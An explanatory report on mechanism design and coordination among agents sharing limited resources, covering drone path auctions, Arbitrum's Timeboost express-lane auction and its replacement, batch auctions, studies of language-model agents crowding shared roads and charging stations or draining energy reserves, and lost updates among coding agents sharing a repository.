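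Suppose two drones, A and B, need the same gap, and whichever yields must wait two steps. Waiting costs A's owner 3 per step and B's owner 1 per step. A goes first, and its owner pays 2, the cost of B's wait. B's owner would lose by falsely claiming a cost of 5 per step, because B would then go first and its owner would pay 6 to avoid a wait that costs 2.

This payment rule normally requires the best possible set of paths, which is impractical to compute for large fleets. If the software uses paths that are merely good, owners may gain by lying. Friedrich and colleagues solve this by having the software pick the best option from a set that the owners' reports cannot change. In their fastest version, the software draws priority orderings at random, plans the robots' paths one by one under each, and uses the ordering with the highest reported value. Drawing more orderings gives better paths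 but takes longer. The researchers tested their methods on problems with dozens to hundreds of agents and report better overall results than a simple truthful baseline.

One earlier auction sold whole paths and was truthful but slow, and a faster successor was no longer truthful. A third repeatedly auctioned the right to move first, but Friedrich and colleagues object that its proof of truthfulness covers only agents that think no further than their next move.

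The payments do not transfer directly to the machine problem. Angel and colleagues note that they work when the designer's goal is the sum of what the agents want, whereas the makespan depends only on when the last job ends. The payments can also favour richer owners, as intersection auctions can.

### What the theorems assume

The machine bounds assume that each agent cares only about when its own job ends, knows how the other jobs would affect that time, and always picks the machine where its job would finish soonest. They also assume that agents do not collude and that the number of jobs is fixed. An agent that misjudges a queue, or always uses the machine it used last time, can lead to an assignment of jobs to machines that the bounds do not cover.

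Friedrich and colleagues assume that owners report their robots' starting points and destinations honestly, since an owner gains nothing from a path to the wrong place. They also let robots wait off the map before starting and disappear on arrival, which guarantees that every priority order yields workable paths. Warehouse robots often have to stay on the floor, so this guarantee may not hold for them.

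The ordering is an enforced rule, because the machine selects which job to run and a job cannot run out of turn. Tennenholtz needed stable social laws because his agents could take forbidden actions, but here a selfish job can choose only its machine and perhaps the length it reports. Running the shortest job first can also be an unenforced convention, as it is for the coding agents in a later section.

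Even when the machine enforces the order, an owner can still gain by splitting a job into smaller ones. The model treats each job as a single piece, but software can often split its work. If jobs of length 2 and 4 share a machine under shortest first, the longer one ends at 6. If its owner submits it as four jobs of length 1, all four go ahead of the other job and the work ends at 4. The owner has stated every length truthfully, so splitting can defeat a rule that is safe against padding unless the machine can tell which jobs have the same owner.

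## An auctioned express lane for trading bots

In a fast market, a trade that runs second may earn nothing, rather than just finishing later as a job on a shared machine would. The firms behind trading bots will therefore pay to go first.

Many of these bots trade on blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many computers store and check. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on a larger blockchain, Ethereum. A program called the sequencer puts Arbitrum's incoming transactions in order.

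Exchanges on Arbitrum are programs. Each holds a pool of two currencies and quotes a price that changes only when someone trades. Suppose ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, jumps from $3,000 to $3,010 on Binance, a large conventional exchange, while an Arbitrum pool still quotes $3,000. The first bot to reach the pool buys ten ETH, which pushes the pool's price to $3,010. The bot pays an average of $3,005 per ETH and sells on Binance for a profit of $50, before fees. A bot that arrives second can no longer profit from the difference. Blockworks cites an estimate that bots exploiting the order of transactions on Arbitrum made $29.3 million in March 2025.

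Until April 2025, the sequencer processed transactions in the order they arrived. A firm could win more often by buying faster equipment or by sending many copies of the same trade in the hope that one would arrive first. According to The Block's *Arbitrum transaction ordering system Timeboost generates $2 million in fees*, bots often flooded the network with these copies and caused congestion. Restraint by one firm would not have helped, because a bot that sent a single copy would have lost the trade to a rival that sent ten.

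### Buying a 200-millisecond head start

Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, designed Timeboost to move this competition from speed to money. It began on 17 April 2025. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *TimeBoost*, describe how it worked:

1. Timeboost divides time into one-minute rounds. During the first 45 seconds of each round, firms send sealed bids for the next one.
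2. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A sole bidder pays the reserve price, initially 0.001 ETH, or about $3.
3. The last 15 seconds allow time to settle the payment on the blockchain.
4. During the round it has bought, the winner can send transactions through an express lane, and the sequencer executes them on arrival. It holds everyone else's for 200 milliseconds.
5. If nobody bids, there is no delay and the sequencer serves everyone in order of arrival.

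Suppose the price on Binance jumps and an outsider's order reaches the sequencer 5 milliseconds later. The sequencer executes that order 205 milliseconds after the jump. If the auction winner's order arrives at 150 milliseconds, it executes immediately and takes the trade. The sequencer enforces the express lane, so an outsider cannot enter it the way a driver can illegally enter a bus lane.

The winner may use the lane, leave it empty or resell access. The winner cannot see other users' pending transactions, which Arbitrum's *Timeboost FAQ* says protects those users from "sandwich" attacks, where a bot sees someone's purchase coming, buys first to push the price up, and sells to that person at the higher price. The lane also doesn't guarantee first place in a block, according to Offchain Labs' *Debunking Common Misconceptions About Timeboost*. The winner's transactions still take time to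 arrive, and other transactions may already have waited out their delay.

Charging the winner the second-highest bid encourages firms to bid what the lane is worth to them, much as the payments in the previous section encourage drone owners to report honestly. But the network's revenue then depends on the runner-up's bid. If one firm values a round at $30 and another at $20, the first wins and pays $20. If the second firm doesn't bid, the first pays the $3 reserve.

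Offchain Labs wanted Timeboost to reduce spam, treat ordinary users fairly and raise money for the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the network. In response to the worry that a few powerful firms would monopolise the lane, the company argued that a dominant firm would have to keep outbidding everyone else.

### Three winners

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) analysed Arbitrum's records from January 2025 to 13 April 2026. The records included nearly a year of Timeboost, with 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million express-lane transactions, about 4.5% of all transactions in that time. Three bidders won 99.74% of the rounds. Two of them, Selini Capital and Wintermute, are trading firms, and the third, Kairos, resells access to the lane. The median auction had only two bids.

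Most of the lane's traffic came from bots exploiting price gaps between Arbitrum and outside exchanges, as in the example above. In an average round, the winner used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks. An unused lane takes up no space on the blockchain, but everyone else still waits the 200 milliseconds because the delay applies whenever someone owns the round.

The auction also left bots outside the express lane racing each other. They all faced the same delay, so the fastest still got first choice of whatever the winner left. In early February 2026, Selini earned more from its ordinary transactions than from its express-lane ones, according to *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi, 2026).

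Firms found it hard to judge what a particular minute would be worth. In August 2025, the correlation between the winning bid and the winner's estimated profit was 0.32 for Wintermute and 0.26 for Selini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Profits depend on how much prices move, and firms had to bid at least 15 seconds before the round began. They were better at spotting busy periods, and the correlation over half-hour periods exceeded 0.8 in the August data. In a longer sample that ended in February 2026, it was only 0.34, but half-hours with higher bids still tended to be more profitable.

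Uncertainty of this kind may also lower bids. In *Impact of Volatility on Time-Based Transaction Ordering Policies*, Ko and Park (2025) assume that a firm values an uncertain profit at its average minus ρ/2 times its variance, where ρ measures the firm's dislike of risk. A firm that expects a profit of $30, with a standard deviation of $20 and a ρ of 0.05, would bid $20 (30 − 0.025 × 400). Bids from May to October 2025 fitted this model.

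The DAO's estimated share of the profit depends heavily on whether losing trades are included. In August 2025, Wintermute and Selini paid about $579,000 for their rounds, which was 54% of their estimated profit from express-lane trades if losing trades are included and 27% if they are not. Some of the losing trades probably served other purposes, such as rebalancing a firm's holdings, so neither figure is clearly right.

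### Transactions that fail

A bot can make its trade conditional on the price still being good. If another bot has already taken the opportunity, the trade fails but still takes up space in a block. Messias and Ferreira Torres use failed transactions as a rough measure of spam.

The share of Arbitrum's transactions that failed fell from 13.83% before Timeboost to 12.61% afterwards. The failure rate was about 11.8% for ordinary transactions and 30.49% for those in the express lane. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the lane instead of eliminating it. But Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi cite a study by Capponi and Zhu that found spam decreased.

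The overall fall is consistent with a modest reduction, since the lane carried too little traffic to cancel out the improvement elsewhere. But comparing before and after cannot show that Timeboost caused the fall, because trading conditions also changed. A failed trade is also not always spam. The winner cannot see what other users have already sent, so even a single well-aimed trade may fail because the price is no longer available.

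Kairos had the highest failure rate of the main users, at 40.8%. In one block, four of its six transactions failed. When Messias and Ferreira Torres replayed each of the six on its own at the start of the block, all succeeded. Kairos had apparently checked each one without allowing for the effects of the others. Kairos also received nothing for the four that failed, so its customers could send speculative trades through the lane for free.

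### When rivals share a supplier

Kairos bids for the express lane a minute at a time and resells access by the transaction, through its own auctions about every 100 milliseconds. This was not profitable at first, and Kairos then introduced a dedicated service for the kind of trading that Wintermute and Selini do, with payment outside the blockchain. Over the whole period, Kairos paid about 301 ETH for rounds and received only 12 ETH in payments visible on the blockchain.

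On 12 February 2026, the two firms stopped bidding seriously against each other and began trading through Kairos. The table shows what followed, using figures from Mamageishvili and colleagues. The second-to-last column compares the price paid with the highest bid, and the last compares total auction payments with the two firms' estimated trading profits.

| Period in 2026 | Reserve price | Rounds won by Kairos | Price paid, share of top bid | Payments, share of profits |
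|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 ETH | 1.4% | 63% | 7.4% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 ETH | 99.6% | 43% | 5.8% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 ETH | 23.7% | Too few bids | 0.4% |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 ETH | 78.4% | 15% | 6.0% |

In the last period, the median bid was 0.0182 ETH for Kairos, 0.0027 for Wintermute and 0.0021 for Selini. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so if each firm bid its median amount, Kairos would win and pay 0.0027 ETH, about 15% of its own bid. Kairos had to keep outbidding everyone, as Offchain Labs had predicted a dominant firm would, but this cost it little. A firm that buys access from Kairos has little reason to bid up the price Kairos pays.

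The DAO lost less than the fall from 63% to 15% suggests, because Kairos was also bidding much more than before. As a share of profits, payments fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, or from 12.5% to 6.7% counting only express-lane trades.

Mamageishvili and colleagues consider weaker competition the best explanation. If resale had made the market more efficient by giving each moment in the lane to the firm that could use it best, more firms should have appeared and total profits should have risen. But the same two firms dominated, and their profits stayed roughly the same. The researchers saw no explicit agreement between the firms, and they cannot tell who gained because the firms' payments to Kairos are private. Mamageishvili works for Offchain Labs and helped design an early version of Timeboost, so he had no obvious motive to find fault with it.

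Raising the reserve price did not restore competition. After Arbitrum multiplied it by 7.5 on 18 February, only 194 of roughly 10,000 rounds over the next week received any bids. An unidentified bidder had done more for revenue the day before, when Kairos was bidding a fixed 0.004 ETH. For reasons unknown, this bidder bid 0.00397 ETH in every round for about seven hours. It almost never won, but it made Kairos pay nearly its full bid.

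By April, the average price of a round had fallen to less than $6, from between $10 and $30, according to Messias and Ferreira Torres. By then, Timeboost had raised 2,443 ETH, or about $7.1 million.

These bots are strategic, but they are mostly specialised trading programs, not language models. A language model that took a second to choose a trade would be too slow to benefit from a 200-millisecond head start. The move to Kairos was also probably a business decision by people at the two firms. The episode is therefore good evidence of how profit-seeking firms respond to a priced lane, but weak evidence about language-model agents, which might misread an auction's rules or keep bidding when a shared supplier would be cheaper.

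### The end of Timeboost

Arbitrum has since replaced these rules. On 27 April 2026, Offchain Labs began recalculating the reserve price every minute, partly to raise revenue, according to its *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026). Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi had estimated that a reserve based on recent price swings would have collected at least 80% of the sum of the highest bids between August 2025 and January 2026. Their estimate used past bids, but firms might have bid differently under such a reserve.

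In June, Offchain Labs proposed abolishing Timeboost. In *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), it maintains that Timeboost benefited users and brought in money, but concedes that few firms took part and many early bidders left. Bidders needed custom software and a forecast for a whole minute. In the discussion of the proposal, the analysts Entropy Advisors put revenue at about $2 million a year since the rise of Kairos. Timeboost had earned that much in its first three months.

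One small trader who joined the discussion blamed the design more than the software. The trader argued that Wintermute could trade with far more capital in a minute, so the same minute was worth more to Wintermute, and the trader's only rational choice was to stop bidding. Bidding for slots at an intersection would similarly favour richer passengers.

The replacement, a priority gas auction, has run on Arbitrum's main network since 23 September 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026). It has no express lane and no 200-millisecond delay. Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* explains that the sequencer collects transactions for 125 milliseconds and runs them in order of the fee each one offers. Ties go to the transaction that arrived first. A small firm can now bid for a single trade without buying a minute of express-lane access. Offchain Labs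 expects collusion to be harder when firms compete over every transaction, but the system is too new for its results to be clear.

Ranking transactions only by fee could leave low bidders waiting indefinitely. To prevent this, the sequencer raises the priority of every transaction left over after a round by a quarter of the priority of the last one it included. If the last included transaction always has a priority of 8, a waiting transaction that offers no fee gains 2 points per round. It reaches 8 after four rounds, or half a second, and then goes ahead of later arrivals with the same priority. The extra points don't increase its fee. For the same reason, warehouse robots under PIBT gain priority while they wait.

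### Clearing orders together

The new system reduces the value of speed, since arriving a millisecond earlier within a round matters only in a tie. But it still runs transactions one after another, so the highest bidder gets the best price. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) go further and recommend that stock exchanges use frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price.

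They target the race that arises when an exchange handles orders one at a time. Budish (2016) says in a later talk that someone is always first, "even if by a nanosecond". Suppose a firm offers 100 shares at $10.00, and public news raises their value to $10.10. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine equally fast rivals try to buy. Its cancellation arrives first only one time in ten, and otherwise it loses $10. To cover such losses, it must offer everyone worse prices. Each firm also has a reason to buy faster equipment, but none gains an advantage if they all do.

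With a batch every 100 milliseconds, the firm usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't, the nine rivals have to bid against each other for the same 100 shares. Each would pay up to $10.10, so the shares sell at that price and the firm loses nothing. A trader who reacts in 5 milliseconds has an advantage over one who needs 6 only if the news arrives between 5 and 6 milliseconds before the batch closes, which happens 1% of the time. A slightly faster connection is therefore worth much less.

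The main objection to batching is that fast trading may be useful. Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that defenders of fast trading say it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to buy and sell. On this view, batching would delay when prices reflect news and make traders wait to learn whether their orders had gone through. The wait would average only 50 milliseconds, but a batched exchange could fall behind others that trade continuously. Budish and his co-authors reply that batching would make trading easier, because firms that no longer lose these races could offer better prices. The two sides disagree about whether the benefits of fast traders depend on the race itself.

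Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep the race going. Ko and Park cite an estimate that conventional exchanges earned more than $700 million in 2017 from selling faster access. If an exchange switched to batches, faster access would be worth much less to its customers.

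## Language-model agents competing for a limited resource

The trading bots in the previous section follow strategies that their owners wrote for one market. A language-model agent instead has to work out from a description what other agents are likely to do. If the agents all run the same model, they may reach the same conclusion and crowd the same resource.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies seven agents (N = 7) that repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station or a wireless channel. The resource can serve C agents per round.

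### Seven agents that do not know the capacity

Johnson's agents run small open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. The models have 124 to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, and Johnson chose them to represent devices that run AI locally without a reliable internet connection. They know neither C nor N. Each round has three steps:

1. Each model receives the number of agents that tried to use the resource in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number.
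2. Separate code adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the numbers from 0 to C. The total is the model's forecast that there will be room.
3. Each agent has a disposition between 0 and 1 that determines how it uses the forecast. If the forecast is 70%, an agent with disposition 1 tries with probability 70%, one with disposition 0 tries with probability 30%, and one with disposition 0.5 tosses a fair coin.

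If no more than C agents try, those that tried score +1 and those that held back score −1. If more than C try, the scores reverse.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | Dispositions adapt to scores | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

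He calculated the results for the first two levels mathematically and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds for each capacity. When C was less than about half of N, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. When C was larger, levels 4 and 5 did best and had almost no overload. The ranking also changed near C/N = 0.5 with 11 and 15 agents.

At level 5, the agents usually sorted themselves into two groups of three and one loner. This limited how many moved together, and at C = 2 it reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4. At C = 1, however, the level 5 agents still overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. The groups came from Johnson's code rather than from the models, since the code lets agents sense one another's dispositions and switch groups when their loyalty is low.

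Johnson explains the crossover by whether the groups fit within the capacity. A group of three overloads a capacity of two but fits within a capacity of four. The starting dispositions offer a simpler explanation, because they are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and so average 0.5. If all seven models make the same forecast, the expected number of agents that try is 3.5, whatever that forecast is. This is too many for a capacity of 1, 2 or 3, and few enough for 4, 5 or 6. In practice the forecasts differ and the dispositions change, but Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stayed at around three or four agents even when more could have used the resource.

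A low overload rate can mean that agents are leaving capacity unused. With a capacity of C = 5, seven agents that each try to use the resource with probability 5/7 overload it in 36% of rounds. If they each try with probability 1/2, they overload it in only 6% of rounds, but they also use it less.

### What the scores reward

The scoring gives agents little reason to avoid overload. Suppose C = 2 and exactly two agents use the resource, which is the ideal outcome. The other five each lose a point, and the group's total is −3. If a third agent joins, the resource is overloaded but the total rises to +1, because the four agents that held back each gain a point.

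Three users is also an equilibrium, because an agent that held back would still score −1, even though the other two would then have room. The same is true at any capacity when there is exactly one user too many. Agents that learn from these scores may settle into this overload, so the experiment is weaker evidence about agents whose owners lose something in an overload.

The scores also affect what counts as winning. Johnson reports that at C = 1, the level 5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, and he describes them as profiting while the system failed. But an agent could use the resource successfully only in the 8.5% of rounds without overload, so these agents won at least 75.7% of rounds by staying away. For a hospital monitor, winning this way would have meant sending hardly any data.

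### The number given to the simplest agents

Johnson concludes that seven electric vehicles sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software. In his calculations, though, the level 1 agents have an advantage over the others because a shared setting already coordinates them. Each agent decides independently whether to try for the resource, but all of them try with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents. Whoever sets them up must therefore know both numbers.

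With two stations and seven vehicles, each vehicle tries to charge with probability 2/7. The chance that none tries is (5/7)⁷, or 9%. The chance of exactly one is 27% and the chance of exactly two is 32%, so the remaining 32% of rounds are overloaded. A rotation avoids overload. Vehicles 1 and 2 charge first, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, then 7 and 1, and so on, and each gets two turns in every seven rounds. The table assumes that nobody can charge in an overloaded round.

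| Rule for seven vehicles and two stations | Rounds overloaded | Rounds with both stations used | Vehicles charged per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tries with probability 2/7 | 32% | 32% | 0.90 |
| Each tries with probability 1/7 | 7% | 20% | 0.79 |
| Two at a time in rotation | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

The probability also needs updating. If the fleet grows to 14 vehicles and each still tries with probability 2/7, 81% of rounds are overloaded. Reducing the probability to 1/7 lowers this to 32%. A rotation needs updating too. Like the rota for ten agents sharing a server in the opening section, it also wastes slots, in this case when some vehicles do not need charging. An enforced cap that turns away the third vehicle would prevent overload without anyone having to program either number into the vehicles. A later section compares visible and hidden caps.

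### Larger models that know the rules

Johnson cites an earlier study as evidence that the failures are not limited to small models. A month before his paper, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested commercial models in groups of three or four, with the same scoring. These agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and chose for themselves whether to use the resource.

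With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) caused overload in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by fair coin toss would do so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson caution that the comparison between large and small models does not isolate the effect of size, because the runs also used different agent personalities and different ways of adding randomness. All these models have since been superseded.

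The personality in the prompt strongly affected how often agents overloaded the resource. With three agents and a capacity of one, optimists overloaded it in 89% of rounds, agents that expected recent patterns to continue in 81%, and contrarians in 70%. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25%, about the same as agents that each try to use it with probability 1/3.

Mori and Johnson suggest that models with similar reasoning synchronize their choices, but their measurements give this only limited support. In these three-agent groups, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, partly because some runs flipped choices at random. The overloads came from agents trying to use the resource too often. Three agents that each try independently 80% of the time would exceed a capacity of one in 90% of rounds.

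Even when the overload rate is low, some agents can go without the resource for long stretches. About a quarter of the agents across all the runs seldom tried to use it, and their longest stretch without it averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents went 100 rounds without it. Three others tried in every round and never got it either, because it was always overloaded. A rotation would have given all six agents access to the resource.

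### One warning about two roads

A warning meant to help agents spread out can make them crowd together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini a daily choice between two identical roads. The travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents using it. Each trip therefore took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all chose the same road.

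Each agent saw its own route and travel time for the past five days. Ezaki and colleagues varied the message that all the agents received each morning, and ran each version ten times, with 60 rounds per run. The table gives the median results.

| Message to every agent | Average travel time, minutes | Agents changing road each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 66% |
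| Which road was less crowded | 64 | Not among the main reported figures |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 | 7% |

Without a message, almost all the agents switched roads together every day, so the congestion moved with them. With the simple tip, they split almost evenly between the roads. The warning then led about 96% of them to choose one road and stay there. According to the reasons they gave, they expected everyone else to move to the emptier road, so hardly anyone moved there.

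This was not an equilibrium. When 47 agents use one road and three use the other, an agent on the crowded road travels for 95.2 minutes, but would travel for only 26.4 if it alone switched. All ten groups were still stuck after 100 rounds. These agents were therefore not strategic, unlike the selfish jobs on shared machines. A price of anarchy would not have predicted the result because it covers only equilibria.

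An odd-even number-plate rule would solve the problem by assigning 25 agents to each road. No agent would gain by breaking it, since switching roads would make its trip 61.6 minutes instead of 60. Posting the rule would be enough for selfish agents that understood this, but it might not be enough for these agents, which passed up a chance to save 69 minutes.

Giving agents different information also helped. In groups of 20, the average travel time was 71 minutes when all the agents received yesterday's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the warning. It fell to 65 minutes when five received the warning and 15 received the times. About 70% of agents that see the times choose the road that was less crowded, compared with 4% of those that see the warning. If about 30% of the agents receive the warning, about half of the whole group chooses that road.

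### How people and other models responded

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter travel times. Half the groups received the previous day's travel times, and half received the tip and warning. Both sets of groups averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if everyone had chosen by coin toss. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices largely balanced out. Only 11 of the 120 people who saw the warning followed the tip in fewer than 10% of rounds, compared with 98 of 100 GPT agents in similar groups.

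Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. The table gives average travel times in minutes.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People | Agents | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With 15 agents, people took the emptier road 91% of the time. This brought the group almost as close to balance as the agents' choices allowed, but the agents still had much longer trips. If such agents were driving for clients, the clients would bear those longer trips. Ezaki and colleagues recruited some of the mixed groups at different times and completed some after seeing early results, so the effect of adding agents is less certain than the contrast between messages.

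Other models also took longer under the warning, but not all of them got stuck. The warning added about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which already tended to avoid the recommended road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing reduced its average time under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But more reasoning is not a dependable remedy, because GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even when it received only the tip, and averaged 92.4 minutes.

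Ezaki and colleagues told agents in every prompt to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to outguess one another. The researchers also did not mix different models in one group. A mixed group might spread out more, as people did.

### A tunnel and a bridge

Coordination can also fail with only two agents. In a test by Hayler and colleagues, two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow tunnel and have to swap places. They cannot talk to each other. The middle cell has room for only one agent, and if both try to enter it at once, neither moves. They lose a point every turn and fail the test if they lose 20 points or more.

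Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast never failed in 50 attempts, and two copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of attempts. Each prompt assigned its agent a different role, so the copies were in a somewhat different position from the two courteous robots in the opening section. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, and a blocked move in the tunnel uses up only one turn, so the agents can try again.

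A second test penalizes mistakes much more heavily. Both agents start on the same side of a bridge. If they are on it together for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points, so one should cross while the other waits. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents failed in 14% of attempts and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents in 10%.

Hayler and colleagues then added their shared text telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. Grok's failure rate rose to 30%, but its average score improved from about −150 to −16. The scores show that the bridge had been collapsing in most of the earlier failures and no longer did. Instead, the agents stood on the bank waiting for each other, which lowered the score far less. The text could not specify who should cross first.

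The researchers also asked models to write programs in advance to control an agent. When programs from different models met, they failed in 17% of tunnel attempts and 18% of bridge attempts. Tunnel programs by Claude Opus 4.5 never failed when the same program controlled both agents, but pairs of programs that Claude had written separately failed 67% of the time. That figure is very imprecise because it comes from only three pairs. Still, it shows how a program with a sensible order for the tunnel can fail when it meets one with the opposite order. A priority sign would help only if both programs were written to read it.

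### Reserves that agents can run down

Overusing a fishery or an energy reserve affects later rounds, whereas a congested road clears by the next morning. In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language-model agents had to share a renewable resource, and most groups failed to preserve it.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point where this begins. Four copies of one model act as electricity users with spare power by day and unmet demand at night. Each can store power privately, add to or draw from a shared reserve, or cut its own use. Each is told to keep its own supply running. They cannot communicate or see what the others take.

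The reserve regrows fastest when it is about half full. Suppose it holds up to 100 units and regrows by at most ten units per round, which happens when it stands at 50. If four agents each take 2.5 units per round, the reserve stays at 50 indefinitely. If each takes 3, it falls to 48 after one round, and the losses accelerate because a smaller reserve regrows more slowly. If regrowth follows the standard logistic curve, the reserve cannot meet the agents' demand in the 14th round. A cap of 2.5 units per agent would give each a sixth less than the 3 units it demands but would keep the reserve from running out.

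Groups of GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 agents all maintained the reserve when their demand did not exceed its maximum regrowth. When demand was 20% above that maximum, their requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum. The reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the agents later had less power for themselves.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that agents that cared only about their own supply would have preserved the reserve if they valued the next round at 95% of the current one. The models behaved more like agents that gave the future much less weight, so selfishness alone does not explain their behavior. An instruction to plan further ahead might therefore help, but unlike a cap, it would require each agent to guess what the other three were taking.

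Restraint becomes harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games and turn them into programs. Half the prompts asked for strategies that served the group and half for selfish ones. The programs could play without further model calls, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256.

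In one game, each agent takes either a small or a double share of a common stock. If everyone takes the small share, half the stock remains and it regrows completely. If everyone takes the double share, nothing remains and the stock never recovers. In a group of four, one greedy agent reduces the next round's stock by 16%. In a group of 256, the reduction is only 0.2%, so the greedy agent still gets a double share but loses almost nothing in the next round.

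Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of users who were doing better. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the group's total earnings fell to a low level. This is a problem for agent-level alignment because, even if developers can make agents considerate, users may switch to selfish ones. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that users have no way to agree on a limit or punish those who exceed it. The simulation also does not predict how quickly real users would switch.

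### Learning to take turns from a meaningless signal

Agents much simpler than language models can learn to rotate access to a resource without anyone assigning turns. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2013), Cigler and Faltings give all the agents the same signal, which carries no information about the resource and can be a random number. The agents learn what to do for each value.

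Suppose seven vehicles share two charging stations and can all see a clock that counts from 1 to 7 and starts again. For each number, a vehicle remembers either which station to use or that it should wait. It learns as follows:

1. It starts with a randomly chosen station for each number.
2. If it meets another vehicle at the station, it tosses a coin to decide whether to wait the next time that number comes up.
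3. If it is waiting and sees a free station, it tries that station the next time the number comes up.
4. If it has a station to itself, it keeps that station for that number.

Eventually, for each number, one vehicle is at each station and five are waiting. The vehicles have built this schedule themselves, although the clock doesn't assign turns. Vehicles running the same program can end up with different turns because their coin flips differ.

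The schedule may be unfair because, with seven clock numbers, a particular vehicle has a 9% chance of never getting a turn. A clock that counts to 70 makes this very unlikely and gives each vehicle 20 turns per cycle on average. But it gives the vehicles ten times as many separate numbers to learn.

The road warning was also a common signal, but every agent could infer from it something about what the others would do, and copies of the same model drew the same conclusion. The clock number gives them nothing to reason about. Danassis, Erden and Faltings applied the idea to simulated fisheries in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021). Their agents learned by trial and error, and an arbitrary repeating signal helped them develop conventions about when to fish and keep the stock alive in conditions where they exhausted it without the signal.

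The clock does not enforce the schedule. In the charging example, if one vehicle never backs off after a collision, the others learn to wait, and it eventually has a station to itself at every number. The other six vehicles then have only one station to share.

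## Coding agents sharing a repository or a machine

Developers now run dozens or even hundreds of coding agents on one repository, the shared store of a program's files and their history. An agent reads some files, spends seconds or minutes working out its changes, and then writes them. By then, other agents may have altered the same files, and writing over them can destroy finished work.

Collisions are common because agents think for a long time between reading a file and writing to it. Suppose 20 agents each change the same file once an hour, at random times. If a conventional program reads the file and writes to it within 10 milliseconds, the chance that another agent changes it in between is about 1 in 19,000. If an agent thinks for three minutes between reading and writing, the chance is 61%.

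### A lost update

Suppose agents A and B both read utils.py at noon. A makes one function faster, while B fixes a bug in another. B saves the whole file at 12:02. At 12:03, A saves its own copy, which still has the bug. This overwrites B's fix, but neither agent sees an error. Database engineers call this a lost update.

Work can also break without anyone overwriting it. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper on concurrency control, gives an example of a stale read. One agent reads utils.py, then writes main.py, which calls a function from utils.py. Meanwhile, another agent renames that function. Each agent has done its own task correctly, but main.py now calls a function that does not exist.

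A lock prevents both problems if each agent takes it before reading and keeps it until it has written, but the other agents have to wait. If each task takes ten minutes and needs the lock for four of those minutes, the agents together can finish at most 15 tasks an hour, the same as two and a half agents that never wait. An agent that crashes while holding the lock can block all the others.

With a version check, agents don't have to wait for each other. Each save includes the version number of the file the agent started from, and the system rejects the save if the file has changed since. B's save turns version 7 of utils.py into version 8, so A's save, based on version 7, fails. A has to read the file again and redo its work. The check must cover the files an agent has read as well as the one it is writing. Otherwise it would miss the renamed function, because no other agent changed main.py.

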